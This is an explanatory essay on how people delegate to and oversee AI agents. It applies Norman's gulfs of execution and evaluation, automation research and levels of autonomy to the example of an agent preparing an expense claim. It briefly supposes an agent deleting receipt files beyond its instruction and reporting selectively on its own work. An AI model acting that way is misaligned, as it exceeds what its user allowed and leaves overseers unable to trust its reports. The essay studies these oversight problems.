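# Delegating to and overseeing autonomous AI assistants: the gulfs of execution and evaluation

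## The action cycle and its two gulfs

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions with tools such as a web browser, a folder of files or a command line. People delegate to an agent by handing over a whole task, leaving most of the details to it and coming back for the result. They also have to oversee the agent, which means noticing, judging and correcting what it does. The standard account of how people use machines is decades older than these systems. In *Cognitive Engineering*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986) described the use of any device as a cycle of seven stages that runs from a goal through an action to a judgement of the outcome. The user has to cross one gulf between the goal and the action, and another between the action and the judgement.

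### Agents, delegation and oversight

Definitions of "agent" differ from field to field, but most describe a loop. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the system perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the consequences, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. A plain chatbot only answers, and the person does the rest. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 prominent products without trying to settle the definition. It includes only products that can do most of a task without continuous input, break a high-level objective into parts, make changes on a computer instead of only describing them, and work from incomplete instructions. It also warns that verbs such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention.

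*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of such a system. A model of the kind behind chatbots proposes each action. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action, feeds the result back to the model and keeps track of what has happened. The files, applications and records on which the agent acts make up its workspace. The paper reports that by late 2026 people were delegating software engineering, office work, web tasks, business operations and parts of scientific research. With suitable orchestration, agents such as Codex and Claude Code can carry one job across several days and many sessions, and they now do some of the checking and revising that people used to do. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* page advertises an agent for office tasks with the slogan "Say what, not how", and customers can close the laptop while the agent continues working.

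Engineers use the word "tool" for the browser or command line that an agent operates, but in older research on interfaces it means software that a person operates step by step, such as a spreadsheet. *Delegating to software agents* (Lewis and Milewski, 1997) contrasts tools in this older sense with delegation, in which people entrust a task to a system and then monitor and evaluate its performance.

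Delegating a task gives the agent authority to carry it out and, as Mittal, Neville and colleagues point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a good deal of discretion. An instruction like "fix this piece of code" does not specify how, so the agent interprets the request, chooses the actions and decides how to report them. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) describes a user who hands over a task, decides how much autonomy to grant, and rejoins the work at the points where they kept a say.

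*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "oversight" for the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. In high-risk settings this can be somebody's job, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that it must be, with organisations designating and training overseers. A person who asks an agent to sort out some paperwork is both user and overseer without being designated as an overseer, and Mitchell and colleagues concentrate on this double role. One of Gaube and colleagues' conditions still applies to that person, namely that an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to recognise that something needs doing and enough control to do it. Norman's two gulfs put both understanding and control at risk.

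### Two gulfs and seven stages

Norman starts from a mismatch between what people care about and what machines let them adjust. Someone running a bath cares about the water's temperature and total flow, but old plumbing gives them a hot tap and a cold tap. The total flow is the sum of the two and the temperature depends on their ratio, so making the water hotter without changing the total flow means turning both taps. Norman calls the quantities in the person's head psychological variables and those in the machine physical variables. The gulf of execution is the distance from a goal to the physical controls that might bring it about. The gulf of evaluation is the distance from the state of the machine to a judgement about whether the goal has been met.

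A designer can bridge the gulfs by making the machine fit how people think about the task, as with the single-lever tap, where one direction of movement sets the flow and another sets the temperature. Users can also bridge them by learning to think in the machine's terms.

The seven stages are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose an employee, Ruth, has a folder of 140 receipt files from the past year. Some are photographs, some are PDFs from emails, and a few purchases appear twice. Her company has a policy on what it reimburses and an online portal for claims. She prepares her expense claim by hand in a spreadsheet.

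1. Establishing the goal. A goal, for Norman, is the state a person wishes to achieve. Ruth wants the company to have paid back everything it owes her for the year.
2. Forming the intention. An intention is a decision to act so as to achieve the goal. Ruth decides to list every claimable receipt in one sheet, add them up by category and submit the result through the portal.
3. Specifying the action sequence. She works out which operations the software allows: a row for each purchase, columns for date, vendor, amount and category, a formula for the totals, and then the portal's form.
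4. Executing the action. She types and clicks. Everything up to this point happened in her head.
5. Perceiving the system state. The cell at the foot of the amount column shows 9,800.
6. Interpreting the state. The figure means 9,800 euros, and Ruth had expected about 4,000. Going back up the column she finds a Copenhagen hotel at 6,700. The receipt is in Danish kroner, and she typed the number as if it were euros.
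7. Evaluating the state with respect to the goals and intentions. The sheet does not match what the company owes her, so she forms a new intention, to convert that row to about 900 euros, and goes round again.

Ruth crosses the gulf of execution by forming the intention, specifying the actions and executing them. She returns across the gulf of evaluation by perceiving, interpreting and evaluating the result. The goal is part of neither crossing, because she starts from it and judges the result against it. Norman pairs perceiving with executing, interpreting with specifying, and evaluating with forming the intention. He offered this account as an approximation and did not believe the stages were cleanly separable. Later versions, such as the one in DePaul University's *UCD Theory*, rename several of them.

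Cycles also nest. In Norman's example, someone has printed a draft letter and dislikes how it looks. The intention "Improve the appearance of the letter" doesn't specify how, so it leads to a narrower one, to turn indented paragraphs into block paragraphs, and then to a still narrower one, to replace a formatting code in the source file. Checking whether this worked requires another intention, to format the file again. Ruth's claim has the same structure. For each receipt, she completes a small cycle in which she reads the image, types a line and glances at what she typed. By the time she reaches the submit button, she has looked at every file in the folder without setting out to review them.

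Feedback can also come too late to be useful. Norman owned a refrigerator with two controls that affected each other, and its instructions were to wait 24 hours for the temperature to settle. After that long, a person may no longer remember the intention or the settings, and can hardly learn anything from the result. A spreadsheet total changes at once, but the company's decision on the claim may take weeks.

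### Semantic and articulatory distance

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) explains what makes a gulf wide or narrow by treating everything a person does to a device, such as typing a command or turning a steering wheel, as an expression in an interface language. The device's output is an expression in a second, often poorer, language. Every expression has a meaning and a physical form, and a gap in either can widen the gulf.

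Semantic distance is the gap between what a person wants to say and the meanings that the language provides. It depends on whether the language can express the person's meaning at all, and how concisely. Ruth can add up a column with one short formula, but the spreadsheet has no expression for "leave out whatever the policy does not cover", so she has to read the policy and apply it row by row. Semantic distance affects output too. Hutchins and colleagues describe someone trying to control how fast the water rises in a tank, with a meter that shows only the current level. To work out the rate, the operator has to watch the meter for a while and subtract mentally. A display of the rate would remove that work. Similarly, Ruth's sheet shows the purchases that she has entered, but she also needs to know which ones she has missed, and for that she must go back to the folder and match files to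 rows.

Articulatory distance is the gap between the meaning of an expression and its form. The distance is small when a user moves a mouse to move a cursor, because the gesture resembles the result. It is larger if the portal accepts only the code 6420 for meals while travelling, because the digits don't suggest a meal and Ruth must memorise the code or look it up. On the output side, a moving graph and a table of numbers may contain the same information, but the graph makes a trend easier to see.

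According to Hutchins and colleagues, a person crossing the gulf of execution spans the semantic distance by forming an intention and the articulatory distance by specifying the actions. In the gulf of evaluation, the interpretation stage spans the articulatory distance and the evaluation stage spans the semantic distance.

Practice can hide these gulfs. Hutchins and colleagues quote a devoted user of the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word". The user's fingers type "dw", and the word vanishes. "How could anything be more direct?" the user asks. Hutchins and colleagues reply that the gulf is as wide as before, but the user has learned to cross it without noticing and credits the software for the user's own work.

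### Conversation and model world

The other half of their account, besides distance, concerns what the person is dealing with. In an interface built on what they call the conversation metaphor, the person and the system exchange descriptions of a world that the interface doesn't show. In one built on the model-world metaphor, the interface is the world, and the person acts on objects there and sees them change. For example, a typed command that lists files prints their names, and changing a printed name doesn't affect the file. Dragging a file's icon into another folder moves the file. A spreadsheet is mostly a model world, because when Ruth changes a number, the totals change too.

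Although the paper is remembered as a case for model worlds, it also describes their weaknesses. They handle repetition badly, and a written script, which describes the operation once, usually does better. They make it hard to refer to a whole class of things rather than the one under the pointer, and their precision depends on the user's hand. Hutchins and colleagues write that "in some contexts, there is great power in descriptions", and a folder of 140 files that all need the same treatment is such a context. Neither kind of interface will help Ruth with a policy she does not understand, because that difficulty is in the task itself rather than the software.

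With an AI agent, the user goes back to conversation. Ruth describes what she wants, and the agent acts on files she may not be looking at. In *Designing for Human-Agent Interaction*, Lewis (1998) made almost the same distinction between an agent metaphor, in which the computer is an intermediary that responds to requests, and an environment metaphor, in which the user works directly on a model of the task. He then proposed treating agents as automating stages in Norman's model.

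### The same claim, delegated

Norman wished for tools that would "do as I am intending, not as I am doing". He enjoyed a program called Pinball Construction Set, which his four-year-old son could also operate, but neither of them could build a pinball table that played well. But he recognized that a system intelligent enough to act on its user's intentions can leave that user a bystander, watching unexplained operations. A decade later, in *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997), he imagined agents that would reserve hotels and arrange transport unaided, and he wanted people always to be able to trace and undo what an agent had done.

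*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) summarises the three types of agent in Lewis's scheme by the stages they take over. A filter agent perceives, interprets and evaluates for the user, as in software that ranks incoming email. An adaptive agent learns from past behaviour to form intentions, plan and execute. A semi-autonomous agent does everything except set the goal and form the intention, as in a price-comparison system that searches several databases after the user enters some preferences.

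The agents of 2026 are closest to the semi-autonomous type, but they handle a much wider range of tasks. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Cowork can, for example, make a spreadsheet of expenses from a pile of screenshots, which is the first half of Ruth's job. Suppose Ruth gives an agent access to her folder and the portal, and types: "Turn this year's receipts into an expense claim and submit it."

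| Stage | Gulf | Who does it once Ruth has delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing the goal | Neither | Ruth |
| Forming the intention | Execution | Ruth in outline; the agent fills in what her sentence leaves open |
| Specifying the action sequence | Execution | The agent |
| Executing the action | Execution | The agent |
| Perceiving the system state | Evaluation | The agent, after each action; Ruth, for whatever the agent displays or reports |
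| Interpreting the state | Evaluation | The agent, for its own steps; Ruth, for the report and the claim |
| Evaluating the outcome | Evaluation | The agent, against the instruction; Ruth, against her goal |

The agent takes over nearly all of the execution. Ruth no longer needs a formula or the code 6420, and one sentence replaces several hours of typing. But that sentence doesn't cover kroner, duplicate receipts or the company's policy, so the agent will decide how to handle each of them.

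Evaluation is harder to divide between the user and the agent. An agent observes the result of every action it takes, and it may well catch the error in the Copenhagen hotel charge by reading the currency on the receipt. If it doesn't, it will arrive at a total of 9,800 euros, just as Ruth did. She stopped when she saw that total because she expected something near 4,000. Her instruction didn't mention that figure, so the agent can check the total only against the receipts and the instruction.

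## Where the action cycle fits delegation and where it fails

Ruth's one sentence to the agent is still an action at an interface, and she will still have to judge the claim when the agent finishes. Norman's account doesn't require actions to be small, so both gulfs remain between Ruth and her agent when she delegates.

Semantic distance also applies to delegation. An agent accepts "leave out whatever the policy does not cover", which the user could not express in the spreadsheet, so the distance between intention and instruction has shrunk. The distance between the result and what the user needs to know may have grown, because a submitted claim lists the receipts the agent included but not those it left out. Norman and Hutchins (1988), in *Computation via Direct Manipulation*, report an experiment supporting the idea that descriptions and direct manipulation suit different tasks. Participants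 drew the same pictures with two programs of almost identical power. They finished faster overall with the visual, mouse-driven program, but typed scripts worked better for placing text labels. Delegating by sentence is probably just as uneven, and clumsy for small adjustments such as moving one line up slightly.

The cycle therefore describes the start and end of a delegated task quite well, but it fits the middle less well because it relies on several assumptions that held for a person using a spreadsheet.

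### What the cycle takes for granted

In Norman's cycle, the person who forms the goal also carries out the actions. Ruth traced her wrong total to a Copenhagen hotel by going back up a column that she had typed herself. Once the agent does the typing, she still has to judge the result, but she loses the familiarity with the receipts that made her good at judging it. Human-factors researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged, and *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* repeats the warning for people who supervise automation that rarely fails. People split goals from actions long before AI. Norman and Hutchins discuss navigation teams on large navy ships, whose members may each understand only part of the task. But the members of such a team correct one another's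 errors as they work, and Ruth can't correct the agent's while her laptop is closed.

Turning a hot bath tap always does the same thing, and this consistency is why people can learn to cross the gulf of execution, as the vi user did with "dw". An agent has discretion, so if Ruth gives it the same sentence two years running, it may merge the duplicate receipts one year and flag them the next. Practice will still help her, but she will be learning something closer to a colleague's habits than to the behaviour of a control. Discretion also means that a bad result has two possible explanations, a poor instruction or a poor choice by the agent, and the action cycle covers only the first. Norman expected agents to go further. In his 1994 essay *How Might People Interact with Agents*, he considered agents that form their own goals and start actions without instruction. He also thought that none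 of the proposed ways of instructing them, whether by demonstration or by a simple programming language, was satisfactory.

Sometimes an action serves no goal of the user's. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Erickson recalls overhearing a father and his six-year-old daughter at Apple one Saturday evening, just after an energy management system had switched off the lights. She wanted to know who had done it. They faced a gulf of evaluation but no gulf of execution, because they hadn't been trying to change the lights. More often the user does have a goal but hasn't finished forming it. Ruth may have no view on claiming hotel breakfasts until she sees one on a bill. If she were doing the claim by hand, she would decide then, but an agent has to ask her or guess. The difficulty of picturing in advance what to ask for is now called the gulf of envisioning.

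The cycle also assumes that feedback comes from the world. The total at the foot of Ruth's column was part of the sheet itself, whereas the message "All 140 receipts processed" is the system's description of its own work. Any display can be wrong, as when a fuel gauge sticks, but an agent also chooses what to report. *From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026), a position paper, uses the term "open-loop gap" for the lack of continuous feedback from agents, which may make hundreds of decisions before they present a result. It proposes a live map of the agent's sub-goals as a remedy. Ruth would learn more from such a map, but if the agent draws it, she is still relying on the agent's account of itself.

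Finally, people in Norman's action cycle evaluate after each action, while delegation replaces many small evaluations with one large one. Suppose the agent handles each of the 140 receipts correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent. The chance that the whole claim is correct is then 0.99^140, or about 24 percent. If somebody glances at each row as it appears and catches nine errors in ten, the error rate per row falls to one in a thousand, and the chance of a correct claim rises to about 87 percent. A single check at the end can match that only if Ruth compares every line with the receipts, which is a good part of the work she wanted to hand over. Norman expected people to want reports of everything at first, but to find complete reporting annoying once they trusted the agent. He compared this with bank records, which people want to be able to review even though they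 seldom find a mistake.

None of this refutes the action cycle outright, because one cycle can contain others. Ruth runs a slow outer cycle, and the agent runs hundreds of quick inner ones, each with its own small goal and evaluation. But we can't work out from this arrangement alone how much of the inner cycles Ruth needs to see or steer.

### The process gulf

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, a paper that first appeared in 2023, take up that question. They start from the observation that users of modern AI describe an outcome and leave the operations to the system. "Alignment" is the usual word in AI safety for getting a system to do what people intend, and Terry and colleagues apply it to three things on which a user and a system have to agree:

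- Specification alignment concerns what the system should do. Asked to "write a TODO app", a coding assistant might reply with the programming language and the features it has in mind.
- Process alignment concerns how the system should do it, for example which software libraries the assistant will use.
- Evaluation alignment concerns whether the user can verify and understand the result, perhaps by running the app in a safe environment.

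Each form of alignment has a matching gulf. The specification gulf closely resembles Norman's gulf of execution, and the validation gulf closely resembles his gulf of evaluation. The process gulf has no single counterpart. It arises because an AI system may produce a result in a way no person would, using representations no person uses. For example, a diffusion image generator starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a picture.

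Terry and colleagues place the process gulf across both of Norman's gulfs because people want access to the process both to control it, which belongs to execution, and to judge the output by seeing how the system arrived at it, which belongs to evaluation. In Ruth's case, the exchange rate can serve both purposes. She can tell the agent to use the rate on the day of purchase. If she later wants to check whether 900 euros is right for the Copenhagen hotel, she needs to know which rate the agent used, and she can't tell that from the figure alone. Norman didn't need a separate process gulf because the users in his examples carried out the process themselves.

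One way to bridge this gulf is a surrogate process, Terry and colleagues' term for a simpler version of the system's method that a person can read and change. Their example is a research system for spreadsheets that writes code from a plain-English request, translates the code back into readable steps, and lets the user edit the steps and run them again. Study participants found the steps useful for understanding the code and for debugging. The system translates the code directly, by fixed rules, which matters because no such rules tie an agent's free-prose summary of its own work to its actions.

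The evidence for the three-way division is modest. Terry and colleagues use it to analyse a handful of image generators and coding tools, but they don't test whether designers or users do better with three gulfs than with two. They also consider only basic exchanges of one input for one output, and they set deceptive AI aside. These limits matter because an image generator produces only an image, while Ruth's agent might delete the duplicate receipts from her folder on its way to a correct claim. People therefore need to know about an agent's process for its own sake, as well as to judge the result.

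Terry and colleagues are also more pessimistic than Norman, who meant his gulfs to be problems that good design could solve. They suspect that none of the three gulfs may ever close completely for sufficiently advanced systems. They recommend appropriate rather than complete alignment, because settling everything before every minor, correctable action would be tiresome.

### What supervisors lose

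Research on automation gives reasons to doubt the action cycle's assumption that people will evaluate results if the display allows it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining work is mostly watching, plus taking over when something goes wrong.

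Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source of information where little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the computer's decisions is even harder. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." To take over, an operator also needs a sense of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. Automatic control can also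 hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

The problem of checking decisions carries over almost unchanged to office work like Ruth's, but the danger of a hurried takeover carries over only weakly. If she stops the agent, her folder mostly stays as it is, whereas an aircraft with nobody in control keeps moving. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

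Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, drew a different conclusion from the same troubles, blaming the lack of feedback rather than automation itself. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. This would have turned the plane to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The plane then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, badly damaged. Norman asks the reader to compare a captain who hands control to the autopilot with one who hands it to a first officer flying by hand. For the captain, both arrangements amount to automation. But the first officer would probably mention that the plane needed more and more correction and wonder aloud why, while the 1985 autopilot gave the crew no such warning.

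Norman adds a case from a pilot's 1987 report. A second officer mentioned that the fuel in one tank was dropping although the engines were drawing from another. He didn't know why. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel had turned to one side. The crew discovered a large fuel leak, for which the autopilot had been quietly correcting. The wheel had been in plain view throughout. In an informal simulator re-creation that Norman took part in, the second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the accident report. People need somebody or something to draw their attention to information, even when it is already present on the flight deck.

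Norman's evidence consists of selected cases and a thought experiment. It shows convincingly that a crew can lose track of what is happening without automation being the whole cause. In one case, a 1979 crash, the first officer failed to realise that the captain flying the plane had become incapacitated, because this captain hardly ever answered anyway. The evidence doesn't show that better feedback would be sufficient. Nobody could test that properly in 1989 because, as Norman admitted, nobody knew how to build automation that commented on its work as naturally as a colleague does. Agents that write prose now make it possible to build such automation.

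An experiment from the following decade suggests that Norman's talkative autopilot might help less than he hoped. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then had the system fail. They measured how long people then took to make decisions, along with their situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and where it is heading). Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. This reduced ability to understand and take over an automated task is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes, including complacency and changes in feedback, and concluded that the most likely was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.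 If they are right, the limitation of a talkative autopilot is that a captain listening to it still receives information passively.

Researchers later studied which parts of a task people can safely give up. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. They divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and shared these between student and computer in ten ways. In some trials the automation failed three times, at random, for a minute each time. In others the experimenters froze the screen to ask the students what was going on. Students dealt with the most boxes when they devised the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer devised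 strategies jointly. But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that automating implementation helped only while everything worked. After a failure, people recovered less well if the automation had been handling implementation for them. Implementation is what Ruth handed over, though an expense claim is very different from a game with a deadline every few seconds.

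Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, generalised the problem as an "automation conundrum": the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about the situation and the less able they are to take over. Norman's 1989 paper had emphasised feedback, but in a later essay on automated cars he recalled it as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. A better display would not obviously prevent complacency, so Norman's later account is somewhat closer to Endsley's.

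### Plans as resources

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected to the planning half of the cycle. In her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, she argued that plans are one resource among others that people use to orient themselves before acting and to explain afterwards what they did, not the cause of their actions. A canoeist may decide from the bank to keep left through the rapids, and that plan helps put the boat in a good position to start. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to each current as it comes.

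Suchman based the book on recordings of people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. Its designers had given it plans for each copying job, and it inferred the user's current step from the state of the machine. It could not detect anything that left the machine unchanged, such as puzzled conversation, so it kept giving instructions for situations the users were not in. An agent that works from Ruth's sentence has better language and far more knowledge, but it too has only what reaches it through files and messages. Suchman's later *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT* examined how technical writing about software agents depicts service. Such writing often depicts agents as servants who need only to be told what to do, and a simple picture of delegation, in which people instruct and agents execute, depends on that idea.

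Her view explains why no instruction is ever quite complete, and why cases like the hotel breakfast are normal rather than lapses of foresight. In the cycle's defense, Norman called it an approximation, and people revise their intentions on every trip around it. That defense is fair, but it doesn't settle whether Ruth had a definite intention about breakfasts that her sentence failed to convey, or had none until a breakfast turned up. A better interview at the start would have found an existing intention, but if she had none, somebody has to be available when the breakfast turns up.

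### Delegates who know more

Economists study delegation through principal-agent theory, in which a principal engages an agent (any delegate, such as a lawyer or a plumber) to act on the principal's behalf. The principal often cannot see what the delegate does, which economists call hidden action, and the delegate often knows things about the job that the principal does not, which they call hidden information. If the two also want different things, the delegate can take advantage of this unequal knowledge. Principals protect themselves by choosing delegates carefully, paying for results and inspecting the work.

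This account accepts that the person delegating will know less than the agent. If Ruth knew the receipts as well as her agent does, she would have saved no time. The account also counts the cost of evaluation, which Norman's cycle treats simply as the next stage. A check that costs c is worth making when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the probability of an error in the claim, d is the chance that the check would find it, and L is the loss if it goes unnoticed. If there is an even chance of an error worth 200 euros and a check finds six errors in ten, the check is worth up to 60 euros of Ruth's time. If a better agent brings p down to one in a hundred, the figure falls to 1.20 euros. Some of what looks like complacency in the automation studies may therefore be a sensible way to save time, except when people underestimate p or L, or when nobody else is in a position to catch the error.

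Principal-agent theory's remedies based on pay have no direct use for Ruth, because her agent draws no salary. But hidden action and hidden information don't depend on motives. An agent that innocently misreads kroner leaves her just as ignorant as a clerk who pads the claim. Economists distinguish between what a delegate reports, such as the agent's summary, and what a principal can establish independently, as Ruth can by opening the portal. Someone who favours the action cycle might describe hidden action as just a wide gulf of evaluation that a better display will narrow, but that description leaves out the economists' distinction, which Norman's framework doesn't make.

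### Where the accounts disagree

Silence and passivity, as explanations for missed errors, conflict most clearly over commentary. To compare them, two groups could delegate the same task to the same agent, with the same planted error. One group would only read a continuous, well-written account of the work, while the other would see less of it but have to make a few of the decisions. If silence is the problem, as Norman argued, the readers should find the error at least as often as the deciders. If passivity is the problem, the deciders should find it more often, and the commentary may make the readers more confident without helping them find the error.

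Another test would plant the same error in the work of an agent that often makes mistakes and one that rarely does, then show both results in identical displays. Judged by the display alone, the gulf of evaluation is equally wide in both cases, so people should find the error equally often. Bainbridge's and Endsley's work implies that they will find it less often in the reliable agent's output. The inequality for checking implies the same, but also that they will find it more often if the stakes rise or checking becomes easier. If the cause is a true limit on attention, either change should help much less.

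On Norman's account, making any display easier to interpret should help people judge the work. Principal-agent theory suggests that a clearer report will do little to help them catch errors the agent has not noticed, and that access to the receipts or the portal will help much more.

For planning, one could count the corrections people make after approving a detailed plan, and check how many concern things they could have specified at the start. If people form their intentions before the work begins, asking them good questions beforehand should prevent most of those corrections. Suchman's view implies that some corrections will consistently remain however many questions are asked, because the issues behind them arise during the work.

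The claim that the process gulf extends into evaluation can also be tested. An experiment could give one group a faithful record of how the agent reached its result, but no means of changing anything, and show another group only the result. If the claim is right, the first group should judge the finished work more accurately. If they don't, the process matters to them mainly as something to control, and the process gulf belongs with execution.

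## Deciding what to delegate and how much autonomy to give

Ruth delegated the whole claim to her agent in one sentence, but she could have delegated less. The agent could have read the receipts and left the spreadsheet to her, or prepared the whole claim and stopped before submitting it. Engineers have drawn up scales for choices like these since the 1970s, at first for machines that worked on the sea floor.

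### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Full autonomy was out of reach, because nobody then had such robots or knew how to build them, so they laid out the options in between. Their table of levels ran to three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, describe the ten levels roughly like this:

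| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person makes every decision |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out an action if the person approves it |
| 6 | Gives the person a fixed time to veto an action, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
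| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Suppose the Copenhagen hotel bill includes a breakfast that the company may not reimburse. At level 4, the agent recommends leaving the breakfast out. At level 5, it leaves it out once Ruth agrees. At level 6, it leaves it out at noon unless she objects, and at level 7, it leaves it out and tells her.

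The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in the kind of consent the computer needs, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the person finds out afterwards. The scale also leaves out whether the person can undo an action. If Ruth can reverse anything the agent does, she may have more control at level 7 than at level 5 with a request she doesn't understand. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

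### Levels for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the idea of levels but stopped giving a whole system a single one. They divided the work into four functions, and a designer can automate each to a different degree. In Ruth's claim they would be:

- Information acquisition: opening the files and reading the text on each receipt.
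- Information analysis: converting kroner to euros, or working out that two files show the same purchase.
- Decision selection: choosing whether to claim the breakfast.
- Action implementation: filling in the portal's form and submitting it.

Ruth could automate the first two completely, ask for recommendations on the third and press the submit button herself. The line between analysis and decision is easy to miss. According to Hornbæk and colleagues, the difference is that every decision contains assumptions about costs and values. Checking whether the policy covers breakfast is analysis, but whether a breakfast is worth an argument with the accounts department depends on what Ruth cares about.

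A designer chooses the levels by first considering how each setting would affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a bad outcome would do. These criteria go beyond efficiency, but the model ends at the action and has no separate function for judging the outcome against the goal. Ruth keeps that part of Norman's cycle when she delegates everything else.

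Some researchers also doubt that such models predict behaviour well. Kaber, whose coloured-box experiments compared ten ways of sharing a task, later questioned whether the models describe operators in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed in a published reply, citing a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real-life observations. They wanted researchers to study the problems that designers of real systems face instead of constrained, artificial situations.

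### Roles for the user

A more recent scale, in the essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, has five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help, such as summarizing a report. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent, can edit what it produces and can take over at any time. At level 3, the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who gives preferences and feedback but may be able to influence the work only by sending messages. At level 4, the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or proposes a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer, who can only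 read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

The consultant and approver roles are easy to confuse. The essay distinguishes them with the example of an agent writing a research report. The agent asks a consultant what the report should be like, but asks an approver to confirm the bulleted format it has already picked.

The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a simple one that only operates a calculator run unattended. This usefully corrects the habit of treating more autonomy as progress. But the essay's proposed test of autonomy fits the claim badly. The tester runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The involvement it needed determines the agent's autonomy level.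 A more capable agent would need less help and so be rated more autonomous, even if its developers hadn't changed when it consults its user.

Like the ten levels, the roles describe a whole agent, but Ruth may want to be an approver for the submission and an observer for the currency conversions, or to change roles halfway through. Hornbæk and colleagues compare sharing control in this way to riding a horse, where the rider leaves the reins loose on a familiar path and tightens them when the horse goes wrong.

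These scales don't determine how much autonomy to give. Designers often automate whatever they can, which leaves people with the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described. They may instead give each function to the person or the machine, whichever does it better, an approach that goes back to lists the psychologist Paul Fitts made in 1951. A third strategy is to divide the work to minimise its cost. In practice, it is hard to know which of the two does a function better, or what an error will cost. Hornbæk and colleagues add that any of the three strategies can leave the person without the final say.

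### Shneiderman and Maes

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) is the edited text of a public debate over whether users should hand over control to agents at all. Shneiderman, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, wanted people to see their options, predict what each action would do and take responsibility for the result. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age against the number of days until a decision on their treatment. His team took some odd lines of dots for a bug, but clicking on them revealed young people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate the patterns that an eye picks up in a tenth of a second. This doubt has held up worse than his concern about responsibility, because current agents can plot and search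 such data themselves.

Pattie Maes, who built software agents at the MIT Media Lab, replied that computers had changed. They now connected people to a vast, shifting network that nobody could lay out as a neat display, most users had no training, and they had ever more to keep track of. She argued that overloaded people delegate because they have no other solution. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, let a user tell an agent to sell a CD within two months, starting at 12 dollars and going no lower than 9. The agent haggled within limits the seller set, and a single level of automation doesn't capture that kind of control. Maes compared delegation to leaving a car with a mechanic. She didn't know exactly how the mechanic would fix it, and she didn't mind as long as the job was done reasonably well.

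Shneiderman and Maes were partly talking about different users. His were mostly professionals with well-organised data, and hers were amateurs on the web. Maes had also chosen applications where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, did little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Her argument therefore gives less support to delegating a task like Ruth's, where an error costs money.

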